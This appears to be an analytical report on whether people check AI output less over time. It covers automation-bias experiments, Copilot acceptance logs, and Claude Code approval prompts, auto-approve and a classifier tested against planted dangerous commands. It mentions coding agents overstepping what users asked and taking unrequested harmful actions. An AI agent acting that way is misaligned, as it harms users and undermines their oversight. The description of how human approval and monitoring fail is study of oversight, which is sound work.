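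Such training seems to have quite specific effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 people a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made people watch for them more closely, and they overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than before and accepted wrong ones just as often. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of participants in this experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis.

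If this carries over to AI tools, a lawyer who once caught an invented court case might from then on check that every cited case exists, but not that the AI has summarised it correctly. Training would need to include each type of error that matters.

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. The conflict is partly about wording, because reducing errors from 20% to 4.5% does not prevent them. The type of training also matters, since a general warning helped much less in these experiments than a failure that people had to deal with themselves. Still, the positive results come from small groups of students over a few hours, and none of the experiments tested participants again a month later to see whether the effect had lasted.

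Variable reliability also improved monitoring in the flight simulator, but an employer would be unlikely to make an AI worse for ten minutes in every twenty to keep people alert. Planting an occasional error is more practical, as one was enough to change how students checked for two hours. However, every planted error takes time to find, and people may come to distrust a tool that is good enough to use with lighter checks.

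### One dangerous command among many prompts

In a much larger and more recent experiment, people approved the actions of an AI agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before running commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most individual users and small teams would no longer get these prompts by default. Instead, an automatic classifier would review each action and block the risky ones. Anthropic cited the experiment as evidence that using the classifier was safer than asking users.

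A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in a test environment and approve or reject its requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

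Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers stopped 6 that it let through, and 110 got past both.

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% appears to fit the claim, but it accounts for very little of the overall failure. If the testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, or 36 of the 910 that got through. Most testers approved a dangerous command even near the start, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought habits from other tools, or never have intended to read the prompts. Anthropic does not report how much experience they had with Claude Code,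 so the early figure can't be taken as the catch rate of new users.

The testers who saw the command early were also different people from those who saw it late, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The group that saw it after 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly, since they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read. Suppose half of the testers are careful and stop 30% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, while the other half click quickly and stop 4%. Together they would stop 17% of the early commands. If only one in 25 of the people who saw a late command was careful, the late catch rate would be 5%, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

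Such extreme sorting is unlikely, so it probably does not explain the whole drop. Randomizing the command's position for each tester would have removed much of the problem, provided few people finished before reaching it. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the position.

Anthropic also does not report the number of testers in each group. If 100 people saw a late command, a 5% rate would mean that five of them stopped it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which is still below the early figure. Chance would be a serious explanation only if the late group was much smaller.

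The classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session had gone on. If the late commands had been subtler than the early ones, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too. The difference therefore more likely comes from the testers than from the commands.

Why they changed is harder to say. They may have been tired, or approving may have become a habit. They may also have concluded from dozens of harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless too. With the starting belief from the earlier example, that one output in ten is wrong, a user would expect one in 60 after 50 safe prompts. The low-prevalence effect could also contribute, because a single dangerous command after 50 safe ones is a rare target. A break would help separate these explanations, because it should restore a tired tester's catch rate but have less effect on a habit.

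The setting probably also encouraged approval. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted file or leaked password wouldn't have harmed them, and a tester who understood this had little reason to read each prompt. Developers working on a live system have far more at stake. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

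The vendor recorded only decisions, so its data don't distinguish testers who read the command but missed the danger from those who never read it. A clearer explanation of what a command does might help the first group but not the second, who wouldn't read the explanation.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad, since it was justifying a product change that lets its agent run longer without interruption. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and small flaws in the design could not explain a catch rate as low as 13.6% among more than a thousand people. But the company chose which results to publish, and it gives the early and late rates without the counts behind them. It also does not report how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters when comparing it with people. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves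 review the agent's changes to important live systems.

Even if the drop within a session is entirely real, it may not build up over months. A tester whose catch rate falls from 17% in the morning to 5% by the afternoon could be back at 17% the next day. In that case, shorter sessions would solve much of the problem, and a user's second year would be no worse than their first week. If the catch rate started each day a little lower than the day before, that would support the claim about long-term use. To find out, the vendor would have to test the same people on several days, showing them a dangerous command at a random point each day. One problem with repeating the test is that a tester who catches one dangerous command would probably check more carefully afterwards, as Manzey's students did.

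### Choosing to use the AI again

Other experiments have measured how often people use an AI as a session goes on. This is only indirect evidence about checking, since someone can use an AI for every task and still check every answer.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a chatbot makes people more likely to use it again straight afterwards. They randomly assigned 592 American adults to do two short tasks with the chatbot, do two without it, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had just used it chose it again for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. People who had worked alone were no less likely to use the chatbot than those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from an increase among those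 who had already used it.

People who chose to use the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer per task than those who worked alone. Yet participants who had used it earlier were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Experience with the chatbot had made their estimate of its benefits less accurate, which is evidence against the idea that users gradually learn when a tool is worth using.

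This could be the beginning of a habit, or people may have carried on as they had started. Yu and colleagues mention such inertia. They measured the choice immediately after the first tasks, so the effect might have been gone by the next day. They also counted anyone who entered at least one prompt as using AI, including participants who did a task themselves and used the chatbot only to double-check their answer. For these participants, more AI use would have meant more checking.

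Using AI can also make people more confident in it even when its output is flawed. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. For each event they could request a plan written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had removed a key step. An on-screen note reminded them that AI can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. People who requested the AI's plan wrote more detailed plans of their own, but they did not check the AI's plan thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence in the AI rose afterwards.

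People who request advice may differ from those who don't, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second study in which they chose at random which of 300 people received it. Receiving the advice increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, as the theory of learned carelessness would predict. This is evidence for one step in a possible decline in checking, since people who are more confident in an AI may go on to check it less.

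*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring checks over time. The researchers gave 917 online workers in the US and Britain three rounds of questions about news and history. Each round included three short videos that contained the answers. Two-thirds of the experimental conditions included an AI assistant that had processed the videos. The software recorded whether people watched the part of a video that answered a question, and whether they asked the assistant before or after watching.

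Among people with the assistant, the number who watched the relevant part of the video without asking the assistant fell between the first and third rounds, by 10% for videos under a minute and 6% for longer ones. The number who asked the assistant without watching the relevant part rose by 15% for the shorter videos and 17% for the longer ones.

Answering without watching the relevant part of the video was reasonable for most of the experiment. When the assistant was giving correct answers, people who had not watched that part were only 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than those who had. With the longer videos, participants who had the helpful assistant also finished 16.5% faster than those without it in the first round, and 37.1% faster in the third. Participants were paid to answer questions, and by then they had some reason to trust the assistant.

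In the third round, the assistant began giving some participants plausible but false answers. Those who did not watch the relevant part of the video then got only about 20% of their answers right. They gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones. They were nearly as confident as everyone else, and average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

A few people did check the assistant's answers. With the helpful assistant, participants asked a question and then watched the relevant part of the video in 7.9% of cases for short videos and 9.9% for longer ones. With the false answers, these figures rose to 15.7% and 13.8%. Some people evidently became suspicious and went back to the source, which they would not have done if they accepted answers out of fixed habit.

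Møller and colleagues suggest that the helpful early rounds led people to trust the assistant, which made them more likely to accept its later false answers. That is plausible, but everyone who received false answers had first had two rounds of mostly correct ones. To test this explanation, the researchers would have needed another group whose assistant gave false answers from the start.

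## Acceptance rates for code completions

A coding assistant can log what people do for as long as they use it, whereas laboratory sessions last a few hours. The best-known log comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot users accepted a larger share of its suggestions in their sixth month than in their first three. They may have started accepting suggestions out of habit, but improvements to Copilot could also explain the rise.

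### From suggestion to accepted code

When the programmer pauses, the editor sends some of the code written so far to a language model, and a possible continuation appears in grey text at the cursor. Copilot users press tab to insert it, or reject it by pressing escape or typing something else.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tracked the suggestions shown to 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks. The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 (27%). Ten minutes after being accepted, 382 of the 504 were still in the file with few or no changes, including 241 that were unchanged. The data don't show whether users read the suggestions.

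Tools also define acceptance and rejection differently. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the developer presses escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, and leaves out suggestions that the developer ignores by typing on. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) logged 55 programming students and counted a suggestion as rejected if the student edited it straight after pressing tab. The average student inserted 17.1 suggestions and left them alone, typed out 1.3 by hand, inserted and immediately edited 17.7, inserted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. By the paper's definition, the acceptance rate was about 25%. Counting every tab press as an acceptance raises it to about 48%.

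### The rise over six months

Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analysed the logs of 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. Users accepted 28.9% in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and close to 34% in the sixth month, according to *GitHub*, an ITPro news article about the paper. The rise from 28.9% to 34% would mean about 95 more accepted suggestions every four weeks for someone who sees as many suggestions as Ziegler's average user.

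Dohmke and his co-authors, who worked at GitHub and Keystone.AI, use acceptance as an indicator of productivity and welcome the fact that developers "continue to trust it more". But growing trust could also be a sign of complacency.

Ziegler and colleagues also surveyed their users and found that, of all the measures in the log, the acceptance rate best predicted how productive people felt. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues think this is because a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. People can feel productive whether they check suggestions carefully or not at all.

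Changes in Copilot itself probably explain part of the rise. According to ITPro, users accepted 26% of suggestions when Copilot launched after a year-long preview, and Ziegler's preview users accepted 27%. Some of these users had presumably used it for months by then, yet they accepted a smaller share on average than later users did in their first three months. GitHub also changed the underlying model between the two studies, from a version of GPT-3 adapted for code to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is rough, because people who sign up for an unfinished product may be harder to please.

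A change in who uses the tool could also raise the average acceptance rate. Dohmke and colleagues ranked developers by how active they had been on GitHub before they started using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active fifth accepted 26.2%. If activity is a fair proxy for domain expertise, developers with more expertise accept a smaller share of suggestions. But even if every user came from the least active fifth, the average would be only 31.9%, so a shift between these groups can't by itself explain a rate of 34%.

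A regression in the same paper gives better evidence that individuals changed. For a given number of suggestions, each extra day since a user had started was associated with about 0.05 more acceptances. Dohmke and colleagues report that the result holds with individual fixed effects, which compare each user only with their own record at other times. Cautious users giving up on Copilot therefore can't be the only reason for the rise.

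However, fixed effects do not separate the effect of a user's experience from the effect of improvements to Copilot, because users gain experience while GitHub updates the tool. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare long-standing users with newer users who have the same version on the same day, but the newer users may be different kinds of programmers.

### Good and bad suggestions

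Even if the rise came entirely from individual users, it would not follow that they checked less. Call a suggestion good if the user would be right to accept it after a full check, and bad otherwise. The acceptance rate is then

A = g × a + (1 − g) × b

where g is the share of suggestions that are good, a is the share of good suggestions the user accepts, and b is the share of bad ones the user accepts. The log contains A but none of the other three.

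If 30% of suggestions are good, and users accept 85% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, the acceptance rate is 25.5% + 3.5%, or 29%, close to the figure for Copilot's first three months. The table shows three hypothetical ways for the rate to reach 34%.

| | Start | Better suggestions | Less scrutiny | Fewer suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 853 |
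| Good suggestions | 300 | 363 | 300 | 300 |
| Good suggestions accepted | 255 | 308 | 255 | 255 |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 35 | 32 | 85 | 35 |
| Acceptance rate | 29% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Bad share of accepted code | 12% | 9% | 25% | 12% |

If suggestions improve, the share of good ones rises from 30% to about 36%, and users judge them as before. If scrutiny falls instead, the suggestions stay the same, but users accept about 12% of the bad ones rather than 5%, which doubles the share of bad code among what they accept. They still reject 88% of bad suggestions and could easily fail to notice the change in themselves. Because most suggestions are bad, a small drop in scrutiny lets many of them through.

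In the last column, the assistant stops showing 147 suggestions that users would have rejected. Users accept the same code, but the acceptance rate rises because the assistant shows fewer suggestions. This could happen in practice, since Copilot applies rules about when to request a suggestion and how much of it to show.

Accepting good suggestions more readily would not by itself raise the rate to 34%. If users accepted all 300 good suggestions and the same 35 bad ones, the rate would be 33.5%. The rate could also reach 34% through a combination of changes, for example if the share of good suggestions rose to about 34% and users accepted 8% of bad ones. About 16% of the accepted code would then be bad.

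Users can also get a larger share of good suggestions by learning to describe what they want. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using Copilot on a short coding task. To steer it, participants wrote a comment or a function name describing what they wanted, and often reworded it until the suggestion fitted. They eventually accepted a suggestion in 81.3% of 59 such attempts. Someone who gets better at this over six months will accept more suggestions even if they check them just as carefully.

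### The work also changes the rate

Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% outside working hours during the week, and 21.2% during working hours. But when the researchers took each user's normal schedule into account, the time itself mattered very little. Users accepted a smaller share of suggestions when they coded outside their usual times. The weekly pattern thus seems to come mainly from who is coding and what they are working on, rather than from people being less careful when they are relaxed or tired. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) lists other possible influences, including the editor and whether a suggestion's length fits the limit the developer has set.

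The programming language makes a larger difference. Zoominfo, a business-data company, gave Copilot to more than 400 developers (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025, *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*). Acceptance rates ranged from about 14% to 32% across languages, and were lower for HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL than for the company's main programming languages. A developer who moved from database queries to application code could double their acceptance rate without changing how they check suggestions.

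Over 26 days in late 2024, Zoominfo's developers accepted 33% of suggestions but 20% of suggested lines. Based on the totals, an accepted suggestion added about 1.3 lines on average, while a typical suggestion was two or three lines long. Either the developers preferred short suggestions, or they kept only part of the long ones, which the company still counts as accepted.

Suggestion length can distort trends in acceptance rates. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could inflate its rate by cutting each suggestion in half. Users would accept twice to get the same code but still reject only once when they didn't want it. With 29 acceptances and 71 rejections, the rate would rise from 29% to 45% (58 of 129).

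Zoominfo began its rollout in September 2023 and took a few months to reach everyone, so many of the developers had used Copilot for about a year by the time of these measurements. Their 33% acceptance rate is close to GitHub's figure for the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues saw no sign that the rise was slowing after six months, but if it had continued at the same pace, Zoominfo's rate should have been nearer 40%. This is only weak evidence that acceptance levels off, because Zoominfo's developers may have started lower than average. Bakal and colleagues saw a slight upward trend within the 26 days, but that period is too short to show how acceptance changes with long-term use.

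More recent data on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, are also evidence against a single cause. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracked how often reviewers accepted pull requests from several coding agents. Acceptance rose from about 60% to 80% for Devin, but for OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot it was high throughout, from the first observed week. If reviewers were generally becoming less careful with AI code, acceptance should have risen for all the agents, unless their reviewers were very different. The paper describes Devin's rise as improved performance but does not isolate the cause. These figures show change by calendar date, not by each reviewer's experience, and reviewing a finished change is a different task from deciding whether to accept a code completion.

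### Accepting first and checking afterwards

The log also doesn't record checks that happen after acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues had participants watch a recording of their own session right after the task and label what they had been doing at each moment. On average, participants spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. They spent 14.05% writing new code.

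Participants labelled 61 moments as putting off thinking about a suggestion, meaning that they accepted it without fully checking it and planned to do so later. This can be reasonable, because the grey text of a suggestion lacks the colours that make code easier to read. Copilot may also suggest a function one line at a time, and a line can refer to something that appears further down, so the programmer has to accept several lines before judging any of them.

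When participants accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they verified it immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time. They edited these suggestions with a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.18 for suggestions they had checked before accepting. When Mozannar and colleagues included these later checks, the average verification time for postponed suggestions rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds, so a log that recorded only the time before acceptance would have missed most of it.

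Over several months, a programmer may learn to accept a block of code first and then review it as a whole. Their acceptance rate would rise and their time before pressing tab would fall, even if they checked just as thoroughly. But some postponed checks may never happen. In the remaining 46.8% of cases, the participant went on to something else and may or may not have come back. The study probably understates this problem, because it offered no ready-made label for accepting a suggestion with no plan to check it.

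Mozannar and colleagues also compared people who had used Copilot before with first-time users. All of them used the 2022 version, so product updates can't explain any difference. The ten previous users accepted 37.6% of suggestions on average, and the eleven first-time users accepted 29.3%. The direction matches GitHub's series, but individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%, and the researchers say the groups are too small to support a conclusion.

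### Measuring more than acceptance

Knowing whether developers keep, edit or delete the code they accept would help narrow down the explanations. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of editor logs from 400 developers who used AI with logs from 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. They may accept suggestions first and clean up later, or they may delete more simply because they write more. The paper also cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which developers later deleted 18.16% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 6.62%. Neither finding shows how deletion changes as a person gains experience with a tool.

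Deletion is hard to interpret by itself, because code may be kept because it is good or because nobody has looked at it. The timing of changes helps distinguish the two. An edit within ten minutes usually means the programmer has looked at the code, while a repair weeks later, after a bug report, suggests an error was missed. If suggestions improve and checking stays the same, both kinds of change should become rarer per accepted line. If checking declines, early edits should become rarer and late repairs more common. In the hypothetical example, accepted code contains almost three times as much bad code when scrutiny falls as when suggestions improve. A company that traced defects back to accepted suggestions could probably detect a difference of that size, if the defects were discovered.

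The time a programmer takes to accept a suggestion is easier to collect than eye-tracking data but less informative. A programmer may press tab quickly out of habit, because they plan to check the code later, or because they are expert enough to recognise the right line at once. Eye-tracking can at least show whether they looked at the suggestion.

Hutchison and colleagues planted errors in the assistant's suggestions to measure directly how often students accepted them. While the 55 students worked on a standard exercise, the assistant occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit, such as one that lowered a counter that needed to go up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of these planted lines. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students identically. Students who spent longer before acting accepted somewhat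 fewer planted lines (−0.26).

The correlation is strong partly because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept the planted lines too. It is still informative because all the students used the same model on the same exercise, so frequent acceptance was not just a sign of better suggestions. In GitHub's series the suggestions did change, so a similar correlation can't be assumed over time. The students also had only one session with the tool, and some may have checked the suggestions in another way. Those who ran their programs more often tended to accept more of the planted lines, perhaps because they relied on running the code to expose mistakes.

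To test whether professionals check suggestions less as they gain experience with the tool, a company could plant wrong lines of code at random over six months and remove any that users accept before the code does damage. In the hypothetical example, users would accept about 5 in 100 planted lines at the start, and 12 in 100 later if scrutiny had fallen by the amount assumed in the table. The company could also keep a randomly chosen group on the original model throughout. If that group's overall acceptance rate rose as much as everyone else's but it accepted no more of the planted lines, its members would most likely have learned to get better suggestions from the same tool.

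## Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

A programmer can read a code completion in a few seconds before accepting or rejecting it. An agent does far more between the user's decisions. To fix a login bug, it may open a dozen files, edit four of them, install a software package and run the tests. The user can check its work at several points, and someone who checks less at one point may check more at another.

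### Ways to supervise an agent

The most direct way to check a coding agent's work is to approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, in which the agent asked before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program or delete a folder). Users can also let the agent always run a certain type of command without asking, or turn on full auto-approve so that it never asks about anything.

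Before it starts, the agent can also propose a plan for the user to accept or reject. While the agent works, the user can watch and interrupt. The user or a colleague can then review the finished change, often as a pull request.

These checks catch different mistakes. Rejecting a command can prevent a deletion, but a series of harmless commands can still produce the wrong solution. Reading a plan can reveal a bad approach, but the agent may carry out a good plan badly. An interruption may come too late to save a deleted file. Someone who reviews the finished code may never learn what else the agent did while writing it.

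*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. A user who moves towards the observer role approves fewer actions by definition, but scrutinizes the agent less overall only if their other checks don't make up for the difference.

### Auto-approve and interruptions by tool tenure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

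The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so nobody in it had used Claude Code for more than about five months. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. The most experienced users in the study were therefore very heavy users, and the results don't extend to a second year of use.

According to Anthropic, users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions rose as auto-approve spread, but they should have fallen if users were just losing interest in what the agent did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that experienced users stop checking.

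The opposing reading is that experienced users look at fewer actions. Suppose 100 turns contain 1,000 actions, spread evenly. New users can stop up to 800 of those actions before they run, and experienced users up to 600, but experienced users interrupt four more turns. The Decoder's news article about the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, calls the rise in interruptions slight.

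Whether four more interruptions can replace 200 approvals depends on how well users caught dangerous actions when approving them. The paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If ordinary users do no better, reviewing 80% of actions individually would catch 10.9% of the dangerous ones, and reviewing 60% would catch 8.2%. The extra interruptions would need to stop only about 3 in every 100 dangerous actions to make up the difference. Careful users lose more protection with auto-approve. For a user who catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see, the same change would lower the share caught by 18 percentage points, and a few more interruptions probably couldn't make up for that.

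Users are also less involved in individual actions when the work is complex. In data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps increase, but a mistake in a complex task may also be harder to notice afterwards.

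### What an interruption shows

Someone who interrupts an agent must have been paying some attention, but they may not have found a mistake. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

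Even a correction is weak evidence of how closely the user was checking the agent's work. One user reads the code and spots a wrong assumption, while another sees the program crash and tells the agent to try again. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, raise this problem with intervention rates in general. They consider these rates the closest available proxy for how well staff understand AI-written code, but the rates don't distinguish people who understand the code from people who react only to its output or failures.

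The interruption rate also doesn't account for how many turns needed interrupting. Suppose that 10% of a new user's turns go wrong and the user stops half of those, for a rate of 5%. An experienced user gives the agent harder work, so 30% of turns go wrong, and the user stops three in ten of those, for a rate of 9%. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but stops a smaller share of the turns that go wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that harder tasks may explain part of the rise in interruptions.

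Some of the rise in interruptions could come from the auto-approve setting. Users who are prompted to approve a step they dislike can reject it, but under auto-approve they have to interrupt, so the same objection counts as an interruption instead of a rejection. Longer turns could also contribute. If users interrupted at a constant rate per minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the rate per turn from 5% to 9%.

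The two figures are also separate averages over all users, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve. If the 60% of sessions without full auto-approve had interruptions in 15% of turns, and the other 40% had none, the average would still be 9% (assuming equal numbers of turns per session). Users in the auto-approve sessions would then have stopped approving actions without interrupting instead. Real behaviour is unlikely to be so extreme, but to support the idea that users changed strategy, Anthropic would need to show that interruptions rise among those who turn approvals off.

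Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement is an obvious explanation for the drop, so it would be wrong to call it complacency. For the same reason, it is risky to take a rising interruption rate as a sign of vigilance.

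Records from other companies have the same weakness. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzed Claude Code logs linked to GitHub data and found that among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had a user who was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns outside the longest 10%. But a user who read the agent's work for twenty minutes without typing would appear inactive. The logs also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

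### Who reaches 750 sessions

The rise in auto-approve may partly reflect who keeps using the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the auto-approve rate rises from 20% among new users to 40% among the users who remain, even though nobody has changed a setting.

This kind of sorting would happen if people who dislike the prompts but don't turn them off give up on the tool. It could also happen without anyone leaving, because users who don't have to answer prompts can run several agents at once and will reach 750 sessions sooner, while slower users may not reach 750 in a five-month window. Only strong sorting would produce the whole rise, but Anthropic's observation that the rise is gradual doesn't rule this out, because sorting would also produce a gradual curve.

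The tool also changed. Users who reached 750 sessions did so late in the period, after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each release. This is some evidence that better models weren't the only cause of growing independence. But a trend in such rare turns doesn't show why a typical user turned off approvals.

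Default settings could produce a similar pattern, because new users start with manual approval. Some of them may have wanted auto-approve from the first day but taken a few weeks to find it, so their early manual approvals would not show that they were being careful.

Tracking each user over time, as Dohmke and colleagues did, would deal with the sorting. Outside researchers have not yet filled this gap. In spring 2026, three groups studied Anthropic's usage data, but the early results in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) concern other subjects, such as how people feel while using the chatbot and how much time it saves. The finding closest to checking, from Stanford, is that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, but it doesn't compare new users with experienced ones.

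### Approving 97% of prompts

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was changing the default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. The company wrote that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a rate of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

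The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 approval prompts are for dangerous actions. One user reads every prompt and rejects 9 of the 10, plus 21 safe commands that wouldn't help with the task. Another hardly reads them and rejects 1 of the 10, plus 29 others after changing their mind about the request. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first user catches 90% of the dangerous actions and the second catches 10%.

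Most prompts probably deserve approval, as Anthropic itself says. Its engineers assembled only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping what a user had asked for, and they explain that such examples require the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. If dangerous prompts are that rare, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything. The planted command in the tester experiment is much better evidence of poor checking, because testers should always have rejected it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter's commentary on the 93% figure and the February study, also describes the picture as more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything.

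Standing permissions, which tell the agent to stop asking about routine commands, make the high approval rate more worrying. People who use them should mostly see prompts for unusual commands, which they would have more reason to reject. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions were broad. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are almost as permissive in practice, at another 43%.

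62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. This can be a considered choice, for instance in a test environment where the agent can't damage anything, but the permission stays in force until the user removes it. A user who allowed all Python programs while working on a toy project may have forgotten about it by the time they open the company's customer database. The agent's programs then run unchecked, much as they would if the user approved them out of habit, even if the original decision was sensible.

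### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. If users generally approved Claude Code's requests out of habit, they would be unlikely to reject so many plans.

The gap exaggerates the difference in scrutiny, though, because a plan contains many decisions and a prompt contains one. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they will object to at least one step in about 39% of plans. A user could therefore judge plans and commands equally strictly and still produce both figures. Users may also reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it because reading it made them realise they wanted something else.

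Even so, users have good reasons to read a plan more carefully. Doing so is worthwhile under the cost-benefit rule from earlier, since a few minutes of reading can prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction. Many programmers can also judge a described approach more easily than a long shell command. Plans also appear less often than prompts, so users have less chance to form a habit of accepting them. All three explanations predict the same gap, but a researcher could tell them apart by varying how often plans appear while keeping their length and importance the same.

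Neither figure is broken down by how long people have used the agent. If experienced users approve more commands in advance but reject as many plans as before, they have probably shifted their attention to an earlier and more useful point. If they also reject fewer plans, either the plans have improved or users are checking them less.

### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

On August 14, an automated check replaced the permission prompts as the default. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the prompts return. Anyone can switch back to manual approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps.

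Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic supports the change with a comparison from real work. It used a model to grade any harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in. Someone about to change a live database may prefer to approve each step, and that session would be riskier under either system. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Still, if manual approval worked as well as people hope, the sessions that relied on it probably wouldn't have more than twice the rate of serious harm.

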